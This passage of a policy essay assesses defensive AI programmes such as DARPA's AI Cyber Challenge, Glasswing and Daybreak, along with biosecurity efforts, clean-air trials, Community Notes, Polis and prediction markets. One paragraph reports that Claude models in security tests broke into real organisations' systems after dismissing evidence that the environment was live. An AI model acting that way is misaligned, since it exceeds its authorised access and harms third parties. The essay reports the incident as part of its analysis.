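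The scoring favoured repair. A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw was real and up to six for a patch, which had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate ones lowered a team's score.

Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). That was 68 per cent of all the planted flaws, up from 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

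DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. A task could be any successful submission, including a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report, and several teams could score for the same flaw, so this is not the cost of repairing one flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws, though the money also paid for finding the real ones. The total excludes salaries and prizes. Even so, $8,300 is well within the range of bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

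The final was also easier than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues tried basic techniques on the same 63 flaws under ideal conditions. An ordinary automated tester, which feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them. A general-purpose coding agent patched 33 when the researchers gave it proof of each flaw. They concluded that a system applying these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, largely because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through.

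For Zhang and colleagues, checking AI-generated patches took far more effort than generating them. The AI models cost about $340, but two reviewers then needed two person-weeks to check the patches by hand. Some patches were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million more for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Operators of power stations, hospitals and other critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five operators. Some operators did not understand how the system would work on their equipment, and others wanted it but could not get permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up,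 had more success through a partnership with the American health department that has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

### What has trusted access produced?

Trusted-access schemes give vetted defenders early access to powerful AI models. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding implies that this helps most if defenders can fix a large share of the flaws before attackers get similar tools.

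Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving its Mythos model to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. This is one of the clearest successes because Firefox normally updates itself, so the repairs reach most users within days or weeks.

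Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, shown below as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report after a check | 1,862 |
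| Maintainers received a report without an outside check | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. That share will probably rise, because more than half of the reports were less than two months old. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted only about 2,300 in early September. But the main constraint is human labour. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they have not had the capacity to report. As early as May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

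Critics give a much lower count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, and Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The broader count was 421 in September, so maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in two months rather than 15. Neither count includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, which outsiders cannot see. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral.

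VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. According to Garrity, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5 per cent critical or high in severity, but maintainers agreed for only 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and ended up with one minor vulnerability. Of 34 later reports that curl published, its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and had yet to assess nine. In October curl began accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves the maintainers work, but attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

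VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful programme would produce the same low number, because nobody will exploit a flaw that defenders repair before attackers learn of it. To find out which explanation is correct, somebody would have to compare these flaws with similar ones that Anthropic did not find. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained after the first results that Anthropic was asking people to take its data on trust. Anthropic's ledger now contains a digital fingerprint of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. When a description is published, outsiders can use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic has not altered it, but until then they cannot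 judge whether the flaw matters.

OpenAI's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, puts more of the work into repairs. OpenAI and experts from Trail of Bits confirm a flaw, then write and test a patch before the maintainers see it. OpenAI lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. The accepted patches equal 24 per cent of the issues, about twice the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed under Anthropic's programme. The comparison is rough, because issues on OpenAI's list may still be unconfirmed and Anthropic reports to more than ten times as many projects. Still, maintainers accepted about 69 per cent of the patches, which suggests that they welcome a finished repair more than another report. Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because when it expanded Glasswing it planned to shift its support from finding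 flaws towards fixing them and deploying the repaired software.

Both companies have spent far less than they have promised, or at least have shown less for it so far. OpenAI has committed $1 billion of subsidised access to Daybreak over six months, for groups including local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. For its work on open-source security, the figure is $17 million in credits and direct support. Anthropic created a $35 million fund in August, also in credits, after giving $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Credits are useful for scanning code, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking patches. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) uses recent flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, to argue that open-source security needs sustained investment as well as fixes.

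OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red gives them specialised models for authorised research and testing. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and has required individual users to have hardware security keys since September. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, the general model with Blue access completed 2 per cent and the newest specialised model with Red access completed 95 per cent, so a vetting mistake would be much more serious for Red than for Blue.

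Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an approach that relies less on vetting. A business customer can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot give the model other instructions. This allows many more organisations to benefit without being able to direct the model towards an attack. Researchers investigating something unusual still need direct access.

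### From a patch to a protected computer

Software patches help defenders only once they are installed. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises the 2026 edition of an annual report on this by Verizon, the telecoms company. Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the American government lists as already exploited by attackers, which should be the most urgent to fix. The organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. One reason may be that they had more of these flaws to deal with, as the median number rose from 11 to 16 per organisation.

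Researchers conventionally publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch comes out, to give users time to install it. With a median repair time of 43 days, nearly half of the repairs would still be incomplete when the details appeared, even if every organisation started work on the day of the patch. If AI models multiply the number of patches, repairs could take even longer. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its May update and describes the present as a risky period in which flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly.

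Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the trusted-access schemes began, so they cannot show whether the schemes have reduced harm. They do give a rough idea of how many breaches better patching could prevent. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent of the breaches where the method was known. Without those flaws, the other 69 per cent would still have happened, and some of the thwarted attackers would have tried another way in, such as stolen passwords, which work just as well on fully patched software.

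For similar reasons, it is hard to say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about how such conflict works. Lohn then considered how AI might change each one and listed 44 likely effects, some good for defenders and some bad. Lohn concludes that the field has too many aspects for a single answer. Finding flaws faster is only one of many effects, so even a large count of flaws cannot settle whether defenders are better off.

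Direct evidence of harm prevented is still mostly anecdotal. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. It is impossible to know from one case how often this happens or whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the transfer.

Defenders' tools can also do harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.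 It discovered three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 test records, so such behaviour seems to be rare. But the scan had missed a set of records, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August.

These tests measured how well the models could attack, but defenders use the same models with similar permissions. A model that treats a hospital's live network as a practice one could do serious damage. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems the model may access and have risky actions reviewed before they happen. These precautions make a defensive tool slower and more expensive to run, and a small organisation may lack the staff to set them up.

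### New programmes in biology

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected organisations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. The first participants, named in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, cover several stages of defence. Fourth Eon Biosecurity screens orders for synthetic DNA and wants to catch dangerous designs that do not match any known organism. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether the model can help its scientists choose better drug and vaccine candidates. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

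These are all plans. Fourth Eon was looking forward to testing the model, and the director of the work at Livermore said only that the collaboration "may help" strengthen preparedness. A fair test would compare, for example, how many dangerous DNA orders the screening catches and how many harmless ones it delays, with and without the model.

Britain announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October, with funding of up to £300 million. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) shows that £100 million of this is government money. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is providing up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. So as much as two-thirds of the total can pay for AI but not for laboratory staff, animal studies or a vaccine factory.

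The lab will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It is an independent non-profit, and the government hopes that philanthropists will add to its budget. Whether the credits are worth their face value depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose a vaccine takes ten months to reach the public, two for design and eight for trials, manufacturing and delivery. Making the design stage ten times faster would cut the total only to 8.2 months. AI may also speed up some later stages, for instance by helping to plan trials, but the lab would have to show this.

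### What physical defences have achieved

Physical protection against germs has a longer record than the AI programmes. Researchers have usually measured either the amount of live germs in the air or the number of people who fall ill, and the results look very different depending on which they measure.

Far-ultraviolet light, which has a shorter wavelength than the light in older germ-killing lamps, does extremely well on the first measure. It damages germs but hardly penetrates human skin, so people can stay in the room while it is on. Eadie and colleagues tested it in 2022 in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria into the air. Buonanno and colleagues tested it in 2024 in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages, which released a mouse virus.

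Trials that count illnesses are harder to run. In an Australian trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, aged-care residents had air purifiers in their rooms, with a fine HEPA filter for one period and without it for another. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) switched older-style ultraviolet lamps on and off in the shared areas of four Australian care homes.

| Protection | What the researchers measured | Result |
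|---|---|---|
| Far-ultraviolet light, test chamber | Live bacteria in the air | 98 per cent fewer |
| Far-ultraviolet light, room with mouse cages | Live virus in the air | 99.8 per cent less |
| HEPA filters, residents' rooms | Residents with a respiratory infection | 24 per cent with the filter and 36 per cent without, among those who completed the trial |
| Older ultraviolet lamps, shared areas | Respiratory infections | About 9 per cent fewer, which could be chance |

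The filter result is encouraging but fragile, because the difference was statistically significant among the 104 people who completed the trial but not among all 135 participants. In the ultraviolet trial, a second analysis found a drop of about 12 per cent in weekly infections that was unlikely to be due to chance, but this was not the main test the researchers had planned. Brainard and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of air-cleaning technology in 2023 and found no strong evidence that it protects people from respiratory infections in real buildings.

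Cleaner air may prevent fewer infections than the chamber tests suggest because people move around. If residents catch 40 per cent of their infections in rooms with lamps, lamps that prevent 90 per cent of those infections would reduce the total by only 36 per cent. The Australian filters were in bedrooms and the lamps in shared areas, so each trial left a large part of the building unprotected. Germs can also pass between people talking face to face before a device cleans the air between them. A trial that covered whole buildings might find a larger effect, but it would cost more and need many buildings to rule out chance.

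Trials in care homes may also be a poor guide to a catastrophic pandemic, when people would cut down on visits and wear masks, and cleaner air would be one of several measures. The trials are good evidence about ordinary winters, which matter most to a school or care home deciding whether to buy filters.

Much of the early warning from wastewater monitoring can come from delays in reporting test results. In New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020, Peccia and colleagues found that levels of the Covid virus in sewage sludge rose six to eight days ahead of positive tests counted by the date they were reported, but at most two days ahead when the tests were counted by the date patients took them. Faster reporting by laboratories would therefore have provided most of the same warning. Wastewater monitoring has a greater advantage in finding new variants, which Karthikeyan and colleagues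 detected in San Diego's wastewater up to 14 days before they appeared in samples from patients.

Two polio incidents in 2022 show how much the response matters. British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there was known to be paralysed, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child aged one to nine in the city. In Rockland County, near New York City, doctors first diagnosed polio in a paralysed young man. Scientists then found the virus in sewage samples that had been collected weeks earlier to track Covid but had not been tested for polio. London's response probably prevented some infections, although nobody can say how many, or whether any child would otherwise have been paralysed.

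### Why patches spread faster than filters

Once a maintainer has written a software patch, copying it costs almost nothing. When Anthropic found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, the maintainers had to write the repair only once. Each classroom, by contrast, needs its own air filter. If a filter costs £200 to buy and £50 a year to run, a country with 300,000 classrooms would pay £60 million at the start and £15 million a year afterwards. Vaccines need factories and people to give the injections, and wastewater sensors need laboratories.

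Testing is also much quicker in software. A computer can check within minutes whether a patch fixes a known flaw, which is partly why the systems in DARPA's final could produce a patch in 45 minutes. Researchers testing a filter have to wait for people to catch colds. An AI model can therefore try thousands of possible patches in the time it takes to test one biological intervention. Progress in software is likely to stay faster even if AI is equally good at software and biology.

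But a physical defence can cover more threats than a software patch. A patch usually repairs one flaw in one program, while a filter installed in a school removes a virus nobody has identified yet just as well as a familiar one. The nearest equivalent in software is to rule out a whole class of mistakes, for instance by rewriting old code in a safer language. Anthropic's new fund will support some work of this kind.

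The boundary between the two fields is also blurred. Hospitals and power companies often run customised equipment on which they cannot easily test a patch, and some of it cannot be patched at all. Installing a patch can mean shutting down a machine, finding an engineer and getting the manufacturer's approval. Protecting such equipment is more like fitting filters than updating a browser, and counting released patches will overstate how well protected it is.

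### Does protection reach large institutions first?

The first Glasswing partners were mostly organisations that already had strong security teams, including Cloudflare, Microsoft and large banks. Anthropic defends this choice by arguing that repairing their software protects everyone who uses it. That argument works well for Firefox, whose users benefit from 271 repairs without knowing that the programme exists, but not for a dentist's surgery with an old router that nobody updates.

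The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's finding that smaller businesses face much the same kinds of attack as everyone else. Many are opportunistic, exploiting stolen login details in 38 per cent of cases and unpatched equipment at the edge of the network in 29 per cent. A small firm can have the same flaw as a bank and access to the same free patch, but no employee whose job is to install it.

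Fixes have also come faster where there is money to pay for them. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The two figures cover different kinds of flaw, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

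Cost is a further barrier. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on scanning with Claude without realising it, and get little useful information. Brunson's firm makes a rival tool, though it is free to use and came out of DARPA's competition. All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so a small organisation can run one without an AI company's approval, provided it has somebody who understands the results. OpenAI's offer of subsidised access could help more small organisations. The number of community banks and local governments that have fixed something with it will be a better measure of that help than the billion dollars.

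Physical protection can be even more unequal, because protecting each extra person costs money. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with a large majority in rich countries. Wastewater monitoring works best where homes are connected to sewers, but many of the world's poorest people live in places without them. A new disease that starts in such a place could spread for some time before reaching a city with monitoring.

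It can still be right to start with large institutions when protecting them also protects others, as repairing a web server protects its visitors. There is much less reason to subsidise a bank's own fraud detection. Funders could ask grantees how the protection will reach people who have no security staff, and pay for installing defences as well as inventing them. For software, this might mean funding automatic updates and local technicians, and for clean air, maintaining the filters after the first year.

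## Do tools for public discussion and shared decisions deliver?

The democratic tools of defensive acceleration need people to take part, whereas an air filter protects everyone in a room, even those who have never heard of it. People use these tools to correct each other's claims, discuss proposed laws or bet on what will happen. Several have had many users for years, and they can find statements that opposing groups both accept. But they are often slow, they tend to fail on the most disputed questions, and people in power can usually ignore the results.

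### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, the correction system that Buterin admires, began in January 2021 as a pilot on Twitter, now X. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and everyone else sees a note only if it scores highly enough. The algorithm tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its political appeal, so that the larger political camp doesn't decide every case.

It does this by predicting each rating. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula for the rating that user u gives note n:

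predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how favourable ratings are in general, and i_u is how generous this rater is. f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the viewpoint the note appeals to. Both can be positive or negative, and the predicted rating rises when they have the same sign. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. X uses i_n as the note's score and generally displays notes that score at least 0.4.

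The algorithm doesn't take anyone's politics as an input. It finds the numbers that best fit all the ratings, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who usually rate notes alike. It also penalises large numbers, five times more heavily for μ and the i terms than for the f terms, so it attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have −1. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and μ and i_u add up to 0.3. Without the penalties, two notes would score as follows.

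| | Approval among the 90 | Approval among the ten | Overall approval | f_n | Score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Bridging note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

The partisan note is more popular, but X would display only the bridging note. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, used surveys to show that bridging picks notes that people of different political affiliations find helpful, and does so better than a method without it.

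X describes each person's viewpoint with a single number "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). A more flexible model could fit accidental patterns in the ratings. One number may be enough for a country with two political camps. But people on opposite sides of American politics may agree about a foreign war, and the formula could then treat one side's view of the war as a consensus.

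### Do notes change what people believe and share?

The evidence on how community notes affect belief is fairly encouraging. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people identified misleading posts better when they saw notes beside them. Whatever their politics, they also trusted the notes more than warnings without an explanation.

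The measured effect of Community Notes on sharing depends on when researchers start counting. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Slaughter and colleagues that found 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appeared, but only 12 per cent fewer over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened. Chuai and co-authors found in one study that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by about 60 per cent, but in another that introducing Community Notes had no detectable effect on engagement with misinformation across the platform. Both results can be right if notes reduce sharing once they appear but usually appear late.

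Notes are delayed both before they are written and while they are being rated. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anybody wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Across all topics, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes that succeeded took a median of 6.2 hours to do so after being written, but the mean was 21.7 hours because some took days. In July 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that X would message people about posts that later receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). The message could correct a false belief, but it wouldn't reverse reposts people had already made.

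Chuai and colleagues found that X had displayed 10 per cent of the 437,396 Community Notes written up to mid-2024, and that 30 per cent of those displayed later disappeared. Once a note is visible, people who usually agree with its author tend to rate it favourably and people who usually disagree tend to rate it unfavourably, which can push its score back below the threshold for display. Notes on health, politics and influential accounts were more likely to disappear. Seeing notes go undisplayed or disappear may also discourage volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that most authors see most of their notes fail, and that the share rated helpful had been falling since May 2024.

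The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a hard test for X's Community Notes. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, found that 93.1 per cent of the false election claims it identified on X carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes an earlier case in which influencers claimed that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and people and AI systems wrote notes correcting it, but none of the notes got enough support from both sides of the political divide to appear.

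Such failures follow from how the algorithm works. When one camp badly wants to believe a false claim, it will withhold the approval that a note correcting the claim needs. Community Notes is therefore weakest in the kind of dispute for which Buterin recommends it. It is more useful against a fake photograph or a false health tip that neither side feels it must defend. Allen and colleagues, for instance, found that 97 per cent of the notes they examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate.

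### AI writers and new platforms

X began admitting AI systems as note writers in September 2025, and the number of notes displayed each day has since risen by 86 per cent. Only people can rate notes, and their ratings still decide which ones appear. An AI writer must pass quality checks on 50 trial notes before it can publish, and X then limits how much it can publish according to its success. Of 65 accounts that started the trial, 32 published notes and 19 were still active in June 2026.

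Raters can find AI-written notes at least as acceptable as human ones. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and published 1,614 notes. They report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) that raters across the political spectrum judged these notes more favourably than human notes on the same posts.

But X has become the largest author on Community Notes, which it built so that it would not have to make such judgements itself. In September 2026 six accounts run by X wrote 55 per cent of all displayed notes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, reply that X's accounts use only the interface open to everybody and obey the same limits. In June X's accounts drafted about 240,000 notes to get about 3,600 displayed. DiResta objects that X can search its own posts and run its own AI model, Grok, without paying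 for either, whereas an outsider would have to buy access to both.

X also trained its AI writer on what raters had found helpful, and it discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. This saves volunteers' time, since the writer produced 52 per cent of displayed notes in June while using only 22 per cent of all ratings. But it also discourages accurate corrections that one camp will reject. More AI writing could therefore widen coverage of easy cases without improving coverage of hard ones.

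Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and introduced notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Meta says it now labels twice as many American posts a day as under the old programme, but the notes cover different material. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked and found notes on 3 per cent of those on Instagram and 20.5 per cent of those on X. Mantzarlis's later article, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026), examined 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned American politics, and many of these offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

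Meta has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, although its Oversight Board considers them an inadequate replacement for fact-checking. Meta's results are harder for outsiders to check than X's, because X publishes its ratings and algorithm while Meta shows only recent successful notes.

### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis is an open-source discussion tool for finding agreement about what to do. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They cannot reply to statements, so they have no opportunity to quarrel.

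The software records each vote as +1, −1 or 0. It finds the two directions in which people's votes differ most and uses them to place everybody on a map, then sorts people who are close together into a few groups. To find agreement across groups, it estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose one group has 80 members and another has 20. If 95 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one support a statement, its overall support is 78 per cent but its score is only 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.1. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49. (Polis also adjusts for groups with few votes.)

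Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a public consultation process that volunteer programmers started after students occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014. According to *Conversation Networks* (2025), citizens and interested parties identify the issues at weekly meetings, a wider public uses Polis to vote, and smaller facilitated discussions turn the points of agreement into recommendations for officials.

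*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) recounts the best-known case, which began in 2015 when three ministries asked vTaiwan to consider how Taiwan should regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Taxi supporters and Uber supporters turned out to agree on fair competition, insurance and better service. The government used these points in new rules that let licensed drivers find passengers through apps. But Uber continued to fight the authorities over licensing, and suspended its service for two months in 2017.

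By 2018 vTaiwan had discussed 26 national issues, and about 80 per cent had led to some government action, according to a much-quoted report by Chris Horton in *MIT Technology Review*. That action could be a law or only a guideline, and the figure does not show how often the government would have done the same anyway. Ministries also chose many of the topics, so they were probably more willing than usual to act. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to start vTaiwan, told Horton that its main flaw was that the government did not have to listen.

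Use of vTaiwan declined after that. The process depended on volunteers and on officials bringing them cases, and the pandemic interrupted meetings. The government also had its own petition site, Join, where 5,000 signatures oblige a ministry to respond. Interest in AI has since brought a partial recovery. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop in December 2024 at which participants debated the five statements on AI regulation that had most divided people on Polis. The organisers reported less polarisation afterwards, though on one statement the average opinion moved from almost neutral to mild disagreement. The workshop shows that vTaiwan can still organise a useful discussion, but not that it has regained its influence on policy.

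Polis has also spread beyond Taiwan. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's next 25 years, and Google's AI tools summarised the results. The turnout was impressive for a small city, but it will take years to see how many of the ideas the local government carries out.

### Can an AI system mediate?

Polis finds existing statements that people agree on, whereas the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. One AI model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and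 the system revises it.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This was a modest advantage, since the mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just restating the majority view. However, the participants never talked to each other, the system did not check their factual claims, and their conclusions had no practical consequences.

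Bakker and others later applied a similar approach to Community Notes. Their system, Supernotes, combines several proposed notes into one and predicts how a varied group of raters would judge it. Participants preferred the combined note to the best existing one about three-quarters of the time, but this too was an experiment with recruited volunteers. Li and Bakker's later trial on X is more informative in one respect, because the platform's own raters decided whether its users would see the notes.

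### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60 per cent. Buterin counts such markets among tools for better collective judgement. A community can use them to estimate what is likely to happen, but it has to choose its goals some other way, and people with more money have more influence on the price.

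On Polymarket, the largest exchange, Donald Trump had about a 60 per cent chance of winning the 2024 election just before the vote, when the polls were almost even. His victory is weak evidence of the market's accuracy, since events with a 40 per cent chance also happen often. Clinton and Huang, of Vanderbilt University, therefore examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. They found that 93 per cent of the markets on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78 per cent on Kalshi and 67 per cent on Polymarket. PredictIt allowed only small stakes per person, so more money did not mean more accuracy. The comparison is rough, though, because the exchanges listed different questions.

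Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, to test whether prices could be manipulated. The effect on prices faded but was still detectable 60 days later. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to move. But the amount of trading can be misleading. In 2025, researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years looked like wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with accomplices.

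Bets based on real information can look like manipulation, because the price in a prediction market doesn't show why people are betting. In 2024, a French trader bet more than $30 million on Trump, and many observers suspected an attempt to create false momentum. The trader said the bets were based on privately commissioned polls.

People can also manipulate how a prediction market settles. In March 2025 a Polymarket contract worth about $7 million paid out as if Ukraine had agreed a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not. Holders of a separate cryptocurrency vote on Polymarket's disputed outcomes, and one holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes.

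### Plurality and its critics

The main advocates of democratic technology are Glen Weyl, an economist who helped design quadratic funding, and Audrey Tang, a programmer who worked on vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister. They wrote *Plurality* (2024) with many online contributors. The book, which uses Taiwan as its main example, argues that technology should help people cooperate across their differences. It contrasts this with two other visions, one in which AI systems run society and one in which markets do.

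Taiwan may be a favourable case. The 2014 protests gave its government a strong reason to regain public trust and produced a group of skilled volunteers, and the threat from China gives rival parties some reason to cooperate. Even there, participation was limited. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* counts more than 200,000 participants across dozens of issues, less than 1 per cent of the population. Community Notes has a similar gap, since nobody corrects posts on topics or in languages that have no volunteers, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out.

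A deeper objection comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who criticised Habermas's ideal of rational consensus long before *Plurality* appeared. She argues that politics involves real conflicts of interest and power, which a search for consensus tends to hide. Landlords and tenants may agree that a city needs more trees and still disagree about rents. A ranking that puts shared statements first directs attention away from that conflict, even though Polis also maps disagreement and Weyl and Tang do not want everyone to think alike.

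Rewarding agreement across groups also makes it harder for a faction to capture a vote but easier for it to block other people's proposals. A crowd of newcomers who all vote the same way cannot win a Polis vote by numbers, because the software will probably place them in one group. But their disagreement can sharply lower a statement's score. In the earlier example, the statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scored 0.49. If a third group joins and only 5 per cent of its members agree, the score falls to about 0.02. On X, a determined minority can similarly keep a correction off the screen by voting down every note that embarrasses its side. This may be acceptable when the alternative is to let a majority decide what is true.

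Publishing a tool's software only partly solves the problem of who controls it. A city that distrusts the company hosting its Polis consultation can run its own copy. Anyone can also copy the Community Notes algorithm, but they cannot use it to attach a correction to a post on X unless X agrees to show it.

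## Is building defences enough if dangerous technologies keep advancing?

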